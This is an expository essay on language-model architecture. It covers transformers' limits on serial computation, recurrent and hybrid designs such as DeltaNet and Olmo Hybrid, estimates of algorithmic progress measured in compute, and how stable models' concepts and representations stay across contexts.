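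Recurrence slows training, which takes time in proportion to the length of the text. Keiblinger found that the slower training can be worthwhile. He trained a model with LSTM layers on reconstructed programming sessions, and runs on longer sequences eventually reached a lower loss than runs on shorter ones, even for the same training time. He compared sequence lengths within one design, so his result does not show that the design would beat a transformer at the size of today's leading models. Mozer and colleagues suggest faster compromises, such as training a transformer in the usual way and adding recurrence only near the end, or passing the summary along once per sentence instead of once per token.

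Mamba and its relatives, called state-space models, try to avoid the price altogether. They keep a running summary but update it with a linear formula:

h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + b(t)

Here h is the summary, a list of numbers, and the model calculates A(t) and b(t) from the current input without using the old summary. Linear updates can be merged in pairs, like swaps, so a parallel chip can train the model quickly. But Mamba's A(t) can only multiply each number in the summary by its own factor. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, but the order of swaps does. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 puts it under cup 3. Doing the swaps in reverse order puts it under cup 2. In a single pass, such models have no more theoretical power than a transformer.

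A modest change to the formula gets around this. DeltaNet, another linear design, updates its summary (leaving out the part that writes in new information) by

h(t) = h(t−1) − β × (k · h(t−1)) × k

where k is a direction of length 1 and β is a number that sets the strength of the update. Suppose five numbers record the ball's position, so that (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) means cup 1. To swap cups 1 and 2, let k be (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) divided by √2. With β = 2, the summary becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which is exactly right. With β = 1, it becomes (½, ½, 0, 0, 0), and the ball is smeared across two cups. The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. Researchers later allowed values up to 2, which is what the literature means by giving the design "negative eigenvalues". The new version can follow the cups and still train in parallel. According to Mozer and colleagues, two other recent designs, RWKV-7 and PaTH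 attention, also track states that an ordinary transformer cannot.

Keiblinger nevertheless lists DeltaNet among the designs that are not truly recurrent. His test is stricter than the five-cup game, because it requires a design to be able to represent any update, including updates that cannot be merged. No design that trains fully in parallel can do that.

### Writing the steps down

A transformer can also get around this limit without any change to its layers by writing a chain of thought. If it writes the ball's position after every swap, the result from its last layer becomes input to its first, and it can use all its layers again for the next swap.

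How much computing power a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how many it can write. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer stays inside TC0 if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, a transformer with a slightly idealized form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P, including Rule 110. With no limit on steps, it can carry out any computation.

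For the shell game, extra depth is more efficient than writing out each position. At the 36 tokens per second calculated earlier for a model of Chinchilla's size, writing a thousand positions takes about 28 seconds. The same machine could read all thousand swaps in a single pass of about 0.14 seconds, and 80 layers would be enough for the merging method if the model had learned it. Each new token also takes more computation as the chain grows, because it has to attend to everything before it.

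*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a conditional proof that many short chains cannot always replace one long one. In its task, a network of points consists of two separate pieces, and the model must decide which of two targets is connected to the starting point. A single chain that is long enough can solve this by exploring the network. A majority vote over many chains of a fixed short length does barely better than a coin toss, as long as the number of chains grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with very little memory, which is another unproved conjecture. A majority gate can count the votes, so the short chains and the vote together still fit inside TC0.

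As a simpler example, suppose the two pieces are long paths with shuffled labels, and each step of reasoning can look up one point's neighbors. A chain that covers less than about half the path provides no information about which target is at the other end, so its answer is right exactly half the time. A majority vote over a thousand such chains is still a guess. A thousand attempts helped in the previous section's example because each had a small chance of being right and there was a way to check whether it was.

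Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the same tendency in small transformers they trained and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a publicly available reasoning model. For some chain lengths, making each chain slightly shorter meant that many more chains were needed to do as well. Long chains also have an advantage on ordinary mathematics questions. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a model the same total number of tokens to use either on one longer chain or on several shorter ones, with a vote on their answers. The longer chain did better across four sets of problems.

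### Do the limits matter in practice?

One objection to the theorems is that they are about inputs that grow without limit, while every real model has a limited context window. This is largely right for the shell game, because a model with 80 layers has enough depth for far more swaps than anyone is likely to give it. The objection is much weaker for problems whose steps cannot be merged, because the number of steps a single pass can manage grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

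The theorems also concern worst cases, and most real cases are easier. Transformers often look up what they need instead of tracking a changing state. For instance, the laboratory's programming model can use attention to find the date format it chose on Monday, as long as that choice is still in the context window, so TC0 does not explain the mistake on Wednesday. Determining what a folder contains after hundreds of commands have moved, renamed and overwritten its files is much more like the shell game.

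Approximate answers may also be good enough, and a problem that is serial in general may have parallel shortcuts for most of the cases people care about. Liu and colleagues accept both points. They proved that in some decision problems even a nearly optimal choice requires serial computation, but they constructed those problems for the proof, and nobody knows how common such problems are elsewhere.

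The objection I find most convincing is that today's reasoning models write at length before they answer, so their depth is no longer fixed. This removes the theoretical limit on the system as a whole, but the limit still applies to the network's computation between one token and the next. A model may also fail to use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". Its reasoning settled on 42, but when they guessed 42, it answered "lower".

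Kurtulush's experiments, published in August 2026, measured how much written reasoning helps on ordinary tests. He gave three models up to 800 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one condition the model had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, and in the other it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with a chain of thought.

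| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

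Using a chain of thought improved accuracy greatly in mathematics, but little or not at all on questions that mostly test knowledge. Within GSM8K, the gains also depended on the number of steps. Without a chain of thought, the largest model solved 54% of one-step problems but only 7% of problems with seven or more steps, though there were just 14 of these. With a chain of thought, it solved 98% and 93%, respectively. Kurtulush repeated the test with changed names and numbers, and the gains were still between 60 and 65 points, so memorized answers do not explain them.

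Two results did not fit his account. He had predicted that reasoning would hurt performance on the knowledge questions, but it did not. Reasoning also lowered the smallest model's programming score by almost 29 points, and he offers no firm explanation for the drop. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens for programs, enough to write a short function, so the programming comparison is weak evidence about single-pass computation.

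The mathematics results agree with the theory, but they do not show models reaching its limits. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and the three models have 28 to 64 layers. The models may well have had enough layers to solve many more of the problems directly, but not learned to use them that way. The models that wrote out their reasoning also did far more computation, and Kurtulush notes that his design cannot separate the effect of the extra computation from the benefit of working in sequence. Aggarwal and Welleck's comparison separates the two better, because both of their methods used the same number of tokens.

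### Which speed a design can use

Suppose the laboratory's new chips take each step a thousand times faster, instead of doing a thousand times as many things at once, and their memory keeps up. A model that answers directly gives the same answers sooner. A model that reasons in writing can finish the ten-million-token chain in under five minutes, when it used to take more than three days. A recurrent network benefits similarly, and training it on much longer sequences also becomes practical.

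If the chips instead do a thousand times as many operations at once, which is how AI chips have mostly improved, the laboratory can complete few more dependent steps in the same time. Liu and colleagues therefore call for processors that finish each step sooner, and point to Cerebras, a company whose chips keep much more memory next to the circuits that use it.

Hardware's serial speed matters only if a model's design, or the way people run it, can turn that speed into more steps. The design also depends partly on the hardware available. Transformers, whose architecture now sets the limit on serial steps, displaced recurrent networks partly because they suited chips that do many things at once.

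## How much architecture is worth, measured in compute

Researchers can measure the value of a change in architecture by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old design needs 100 units of training compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs only 20, the gain is 5. The same measure works for improvements to training text or procedure, so researchers can compare different kinds of improvement with each other and with the growth of hardware.

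### Gains that grow with scale

A single number can fully describe an improvement only if the proportion of compute saved is the same at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues allow for savings that vary by defining the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method's performance with compute C.

Suppose the reducible error falls as C^−0.05 with the old method and as C^−0.06 with the new one, so that both have an error of 1 at one unit of compute. Equal performance then requires

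(C / f)^−0.06 = C^−0.05

which gives f(C) = C^(1/6). At one unit, the new method saves nothing. At 64 units it is worth a factor of two, at a million units a factor of ten, and at a trillion units a factor of a hundred. A researcher who compared the methods only on small budgets could easily dismiss the better one.

If the exponents were equal and the new method had a smaller coefficient (the constant that multiplies the power of C), the gain would be the same at every compute budget. Much of the dispute about architecture is about whether a new design changes the exponent or only the coefficient.

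### The 22,000-fold estimate

The estimate that later work has mostly tried to explain or correct comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Their formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with one addition, which is that every parameter and every training token counts for more as the years pass:

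L = A / (N × e^(g × t))^α + B / (D × e^(h × t))^β

Here t is the publication date in years from a fixed starting point, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. The formula leaves out the floor, E, because the historical results were too noisy to estimate it.

According to this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore improved around 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same years, so even on this estimate compute contributed more than methods did.

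Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some improvements help more at large scale than at small scale. Versions of their formula in which the exponents could change predicted held-out results almost as well, so the historical record alone could not show whether better methods had brought constant gains or growing ones.

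The same data gave a gain of only 7.2 for the transformer over earlier designs, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This figure is based on the assumption that transformers cut the loss by the same proportion at every scale. If their advantage grows with compute, the formula counts that growth as progress over time.

### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. In a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced the modern components with older ones, one at a time. An older way of representing word order increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The factor was 1.87 for rescaling the numbers after each part of a layer instead of before it, and 1.67 for an older training algorithm. Some widely adopted changes made hardly any difference.

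These factors do not simply multiply. Based on separate tests, Gundlach and colleagues expected that reverting four components at once would reduce compute efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but they measured a factor of only 1.33. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, while the actual gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would probably run worse than a Model T did. Testing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

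Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token, contributed a factor of about 2. Better data contributed a factor of about 3, and better ways of cutting text into tokens about 1.6. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76, far below 22,000.

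The team then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. After subtracting 1.9 from the loss to account for the unpredictability of text, the fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components barely affected the exponent.

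Extending these curves to a typical large budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule for dividing compute between size and data to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and newer components | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

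The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain. Only the first two changes grow in value with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total. In an earlier version of the work, which Gundlach and colleagues summarized for the machine-learning conference ICML, the total was 6,930, about twice the revised figure, but the share was nearly the same, at close to 90%.

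Only the first of these two changes concerns architecture. The second corrected a planning mistake, and its figure of 3.7 assumes that developers had been following the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

### Progress compared with what?

If a better method's advantage grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Suppose a laboratory adopts the better method from the worked example, never improves it, and raises its budget fivefold each year. Its budget will grow from 100,000 units to ten billion in about seven years. The old method would need a million units to match the laboratory's results at the start and a trillion at the end, so the gain over the old method rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, or about 38% a year. Measured against the method the laboratory used in the first year, there is no progress because the method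 hasn't changed.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with their own curves. They imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with compute budgets growing at the historical rate. How fast the gain from these models grows depends on the baseline. It grows by about 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 over ordinary transformers.

Some of the apparently steady invention may therefore reflect the transformer's advantage growing with compute budgets. Developers with small budgets would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have improved compute efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they allow for a decade of hardware improvement.

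### How far to trust these figures

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the estimate. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to choosing among about 81 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for Chinchilla, according to its own scaling law. The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the 2023 budget means extending the curve to more than 60,000 times as much compute.

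Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, or less than 0.007. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the fitted coefficients fixed instead. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the total in each case, so the ranking is much more certain than the amounts.

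The LSTMs may also have been a weak baseline. They had one layer, because two layers did worse at these sizes. All models trained on 128-token passages, but training propagated the LSTMs' errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. The team found very little published advice on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a different problem with the 22,000 figure. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods also use more data, a fit to historical results credits some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress in methods. The fit overestimates progress if they use less data because they feel less need for it. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a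 year, a moderate correlation between method quality and data use lowered the estimate to 16.5% or raised it to 93%, depending on the correlation's direction.

Whitfill's evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They calculated the rate by dividing by the data exponent, β, which their fit puts at about 0.04. Experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. If that value is correct, their estimated rate is about nine times too high.

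Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Because the correction applies to the yearly rate, it would cut the whole estimate from 22,000 to about 3. That is less than the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly on tiny models, so the full correction is almost certainly too strong.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the explanation by Gundlach and colleagues. He counts the transformer and the later Chinchilla correction as big steps, but thinks other improvements in learning algorithms have probably brought less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He regards the 8-month halving time as mostly an artifact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress.

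As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years, or a halving every nine months. This seems to support the rapid estimate, but costs can fall this fast even if architecture improves slowly. Byrnes suggests that the 600 could be the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses he chose to be plausible, and he says he has no experience training language models.

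Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that the yearly gain is about fourfold, and Byrnes suspects double-counting there too. When a company adds chips, the share of their computing power that it can use may drop from 60% to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain. Anyone who also counts the new chips at full value counts that improvement twice.

Byrnes was puzzled that the reconstruction seemed to explain the whole 22,000 while leaving out techniques that made long context windows practical, which he considers very important. The latest version leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and those techniques could account for some of it.

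### Comparing companies' models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied more recent models and used a benchmark score instead of loss. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They fitted a regression of this form:

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = b₀ + b × log C + period + developer + remainder

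Here y is the model's score and C is its training compute. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage (its "secret sauce"), and the remainder captures what is specific to one model. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the left-hand side, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

Compute accounted for most of the score of the very best models, with a share of 77% for Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first part of the period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the leader in the last part. The top model's compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared progress contributed a factor of only 7.5.

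Methods mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency typically got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

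The regression cannot isolate the effect of architecture, so it is not strong evidence for scale over architecture. The developer term combines architecture with better data, fine-tuning and good engineering. It also includes the benefit of learning from a larger model's output, but the compute figure is 6 × N × D for the small model and leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. What a company learns over time is in the remainder.

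The regression also estimates a single effect of compute for all models. If a shared method works better at larger scale, its extra benefit is counted as a benefit of compute. Nearly all of these models were transformers or close relatives, so the 88% measures compute's contribution after the field had settled on an architecture. A similar amount of compute spent on LSTMs might have achieved much less.

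### Attention and recurrence together

Newer recurrent designs do far better than LSTMs, so the comparison with LSTMs understates what recurrence can do. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with transformers and with xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM that trains in parallel, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at equal compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute.

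The main reason was that a transformer reading passages of 8,192 tokens uses a lot of computation to compare tokens with one another, and xLSTM can use that computation for a bigger model. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models of each size, the two designs had almost the same loss. Their transformers used full attention in every layer, which takes more computation than many current designs do. Several members of the team work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM.

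A recurrent network can have a low average loss and still be unreliable at looking things up. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, gave models a list of 128 ones and zeros and asked for one entry. A purely recurrent model was right 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A transformer and a hybrid with both kinds of layer were nearly perfect.

The same team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, then made the cleanest large comparison so far between a transformer and a hybrid. They started with Olmo 3 7B, an open model in which every fourth layer uses full attention and the rest use attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens, which takes less compute. They replaced the limited-attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let old information fade, and allowed it negative eigenvalues so that it can follow the shell game. The hybrid has 7.0 billion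 parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and was trained at about the same speed on up to 6 trillion tokens of nearly the same text.

The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU. Because each token takes about the same compute in both models, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by those factors in three to five months.

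The benefit was larger for long inputs. RULER is a benchmark that tests whether models can find and use information in long texts. Before the test, the team adapted the models to long inputs, using YaRN for both and a newer method, DroPE, for the hybrid only. The table gives the scores by input length in tokens.

| Model and method | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
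| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens is the difference between the last row and the first, so it includes the effect of DroPE as well as that of the architecture. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6 points. On the shortest inputs, the hybrid was 3 points behind.

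Straight after pretraining, the hybrid also scored lower on programming (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). A further stage of training on selected text reversed both results. But the finished hybrid still scored slightly lower on two benchmarks that the developers of Olmo 3 had not used while designing it: LBPP, a set of programming problems (16.8 against 17.7), and DM Math (23.4 against 23.6). The models' training differed more in the later stages than in pretraining, so the token savings are better evidence about architecture than the final scores are.

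Merrill and colleagues trained smaller transformers and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, to see whether the gain depends on scale. The scaling exponents were too similar to tell apart. When the team fixed them at 0.22 for both designs, the hybrid's data coefficient, B, was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, a clear statistical difference. The hybrid's coefficient is 12% lower, and because loss falls so slowly with data, a transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text to reach the same loss, other things being equal.

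They also project that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3-fold for a model with a billion parameters to 1.9-fold for one with 70 billion. This projection uses a looser fit, with free exponents, and extrapolates to models far larger than those in the runs. At 10²² FLOP, that fit's confidence interval for the difference in loss includes zero. The experiments support a roughly constant gain much better than a growing one.

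### Why tracking cups might help with exams

Merrill and colleagues use an existing theory to explain why a design that can follow the shell game should learn exam material from less text. In this theory, predicting language consists of a huge number of separate small tasks, a few common and most rare. A model learns each task after seeing enough examples of it, so it learns the common ones first. It learns each task all at once, but its average loss falls smoothly because there are so many tasks.

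They add that an architecture can express only some of these tasks compactly. It has to approximate the others with something like a large lookup table, which takes more examples to fill. Suppose that 10% of tasks are of this awkward kind and that each needs 100 times as many examples. With a data exponent of 0.22, the coefficient is multiplied by

0.9 + 0.1 × 100^0.22 ≈ 1.18

and the model needs about twice as much text to reach the same loss. An architecture that can express those tasks saves this factor at every scale. The exponent stays the same, because it depends only on how quickly tasks become rarer. In a version of the theory that limits model size instead of data, parameters that no longer hold lookup tables are free for other tasks, so a model may improve even on tasks that its old architecture could already express.

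The theory fits the measured coefficients, but one of the team's experiments counts against it. Removing negative eigenvalues made the hybrid much worse at tracking changing states in synthetic tests, as expected, yet its loss on ordinary text improved with scale almost exactly as before. Some other benefit of Gated DeltaNet may therefore explain much of the gain, although nobody has worked out exactly what the restricted version can express.

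In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the two architectures' losses word by word. On content words, such as nouns and verbs, the hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 on average, so it gave the correct token about 4% more probability. The difference was 0.024 on grammatical words and almost nothing on long repeated phrases, which attention can copy. In short constructed texts, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers help a model keep track of the people and things a text describes. This is consistent with state tracking in a broad sense, even if following exact swaps turns out to matter little.

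Other teams have also found that mixing attention with other layer types works. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs. Another model, with hundreds of billions of parameters, has one ordinary attention layer for every seven linear ones. The Chinese model families Qwen and Kimi include hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative.

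### Can architecture change the exponent?

The Olmo experiments found a better coefficient and no detectable change in the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that this is what to expect from almost any current design. They propose that the loss follows

L = c₁ / τ^(1/3) + c₂ / m + c₃ / ℓ + L₀

where τ measures how long training has run, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the floor. Each exponent has a general cause. Learning slows down in a regular way as predictions become more confident, because of the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. A network stores more concepts than its width has room for, so they interfere, and widening it reduces the interference in proportion. Its layers mostly do similar work and average out one another's errors, so extra depth helps in proportion too.

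With the best division of resources, the reducible error then falls as C^(−1/6), whatever the details of the architecture. Data from three model families fit this law well, but all three are transformer families, so the data cannot show that other designs obey it. Liu and Gore present the law as a hypothesis and mention early evidence of other classes with different exponents.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, using a theory in which statistics of the text determine the exponents for learning from limited data and a broad class of architectures shares them. Shallow networks probably fall outside this class and scale much worse. The two theories differ on whether different text would change the exponent, but in both, most architectures differ only in their coefficients.

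An architecture can be worth a lot of compute even if it lowers only the coefficient of a scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged. If the reducible error falls as C^(−1/6), where C is compute, a design that cuts the coefficient by 10% is worth 1.9 times the compute, and one that halves it is worth 64 times.

The LSTM results are the main evidence on the other side. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an earlier study of speech recordings in which transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs, though other studies they mention found that architecture made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues' own LSTM had only one layer, so it may be one of the shallow designs that scale worse. In that case, the move to transformers did improve the exponent, but later designs may not be able to improve it similarly.

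The tiny models may also have been too early in their development. According to Liu and Gore, exponents depend on the data while a model still spreads its predictions over many tokens, and they stabilize later. The transformers in the experiments had an exponent of 0.093, well below one sixth, which suggests they had not reached that stage. If the two curves become parallel at larger budgets, the gap stops widening. If it stopped at the last measured point, the transformer would be worth a factor of about 29, and the estimate of 352 for 2023 would be far too high. Training LSTMs with thousands of times more compute would help settle this, but few laboratories have a reason to pay for it.

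A design with a better exponent could be hard to recognize. When extended downward, the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM performs better below that point. If the crossing for some future architecture were at 10²⁰ FLOP, as it might be, that architecture would lose every test that a small research group could run.

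## Abstraction stability: whether concepts hold when the surface changes

A design could have a large compute-equivalent gain and still fail when a problem's surface details change, because neither loss nor an ordinary benchmark score compares a model's answers to two versions of the same problem.

Suppose two trains start 300 kilometers apart and approach each other at 60 and 90 kilometers per hour. The gap shrinks by 150 kilometers every hour, so they meet after two hours. By the same rule, two ferries 240 kilometers apart, approaching each other at 30 and 50 kilometers per hour, meet after three hours. Suppose a model gets the trains right. If it then answers "two hours" for the ferries, it has probably memorized an answer. If it answers "twelve hours", it has subtracted the speeds instead of adding them as it did for the trains.

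Using the right rule in both problems is an example of behavioral abstraction stability. Internal abstraction stability means that a concept's vector in the network keeps the same relations to other concepts' vectors across contexts. The vector for "ferry" may shift between a timetable and a holiday story, but it should stay closer to "boat" than to "bus" in both.

Accuracy does not measure whether a model can still apply a rule when a problem is reworded. Suppose two models each answer two versions of 100 problems. The first solves both versions of 50 problems and neither version of the rest. The second solves exactly one version of every problem. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the second never applies a rule successfully to both versions of a problem.

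Stability is also narrower than generalization, which includes handling harder problems and unfamiliar rules. Memorization is one cause of instability. Changing the numbers in a problem, as Kurtulush did with school word problems, is a good way to detect memorization, but a model can handle any numbers in a train problem and still fail when ferries replace the trains.

A single failure on a reworded problem is weak evidence that the rewording caused it, because most models generate text partly at random. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of two versions of a problem, it will solve exactly one of them 18% of the time, even if the rewording makes no difference. So a proper test has to run both versions repeatedly.

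Scoring can also create instability that is not in the model. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested the official exact-match scorer for DROP, a set of reading questions. The scorer accepted all the original correct answers, but only a third of them after the researchers changed conventions such as spelling or date format without changing the meaning.

### Comparing the insides of two networks

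In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that visible things are imperfect copies of a deeper reality. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from text and another from images.

Researchers can compare two networks by comparing how each network's vectors relate to one another. For example, they can give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether pictures with similar vectors have captions with similar vectors. They cannot compare the vectors number by number, because the vectors may have different lengths and the tenth number in one network need not correspond to the tenth in the other.

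One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), takes each network's table of similarities between every pair of items and scores how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbors, lists the ten items closest to each item in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. If a picture of a ferry and its caption share three of their ten neighbors, that item scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all items.

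Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks can get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width. In a very wide network, random vectors are almost unrelated to each other, so each item resembles only itself, and any two such tables look alike. For purely random vectors, the expected CKA score is about

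d / (n + d)

where d is the width of both networks and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, this is 0.16 for networks with a width of 192 and 0.89 for networks with a width of 8,192. Real networks' vectors are far from random, so the effect on them is smaller. The neighbor measure is nearly immune, because two random lists of ten overlap by only about 1% at any width.

Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 chances of a high score, while comparing a 40-layer network with an 80-layer one gives 3,200.

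To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one network, so that the ferry picture might face a caption about a cathedral, and reran the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then found the threshold that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with negative results set to zero. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4, but stays at 0.49 if the threshold is 0.01.

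The team applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the 2024 method. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For the neighbor measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The team concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, not on an overall geometry, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

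However, CKA covers the whole set of items and depends on exact similarities, while the neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences. It computed each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counted the links that two networks shared. After the same correction, this overlap also rose with capability. The paper concluded that networks converge on the overall pattern of relations as well as on local neighborhoods.

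That conclusion may be too strong. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are local. This would also help explain the 0.97 correlation between the new measure and the neighbor measure across the 204 pairs.

Their result on distances is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight of

e^(−|ln(d₁ / d₂)| / τ)

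where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, 39% when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. The networks' average agreement on neighbors fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the rise with capability also flattened. More capable models therefore agree more about which things belong together, with much weaker evidence that they agree more about how far apart those things are.

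### What context does to a concept

Two networks can represent a concept the same way even if neither represents it stably. For example, two models could have identical representations of "ferry" in a caption, and both could fail to preserve them in a word problem.

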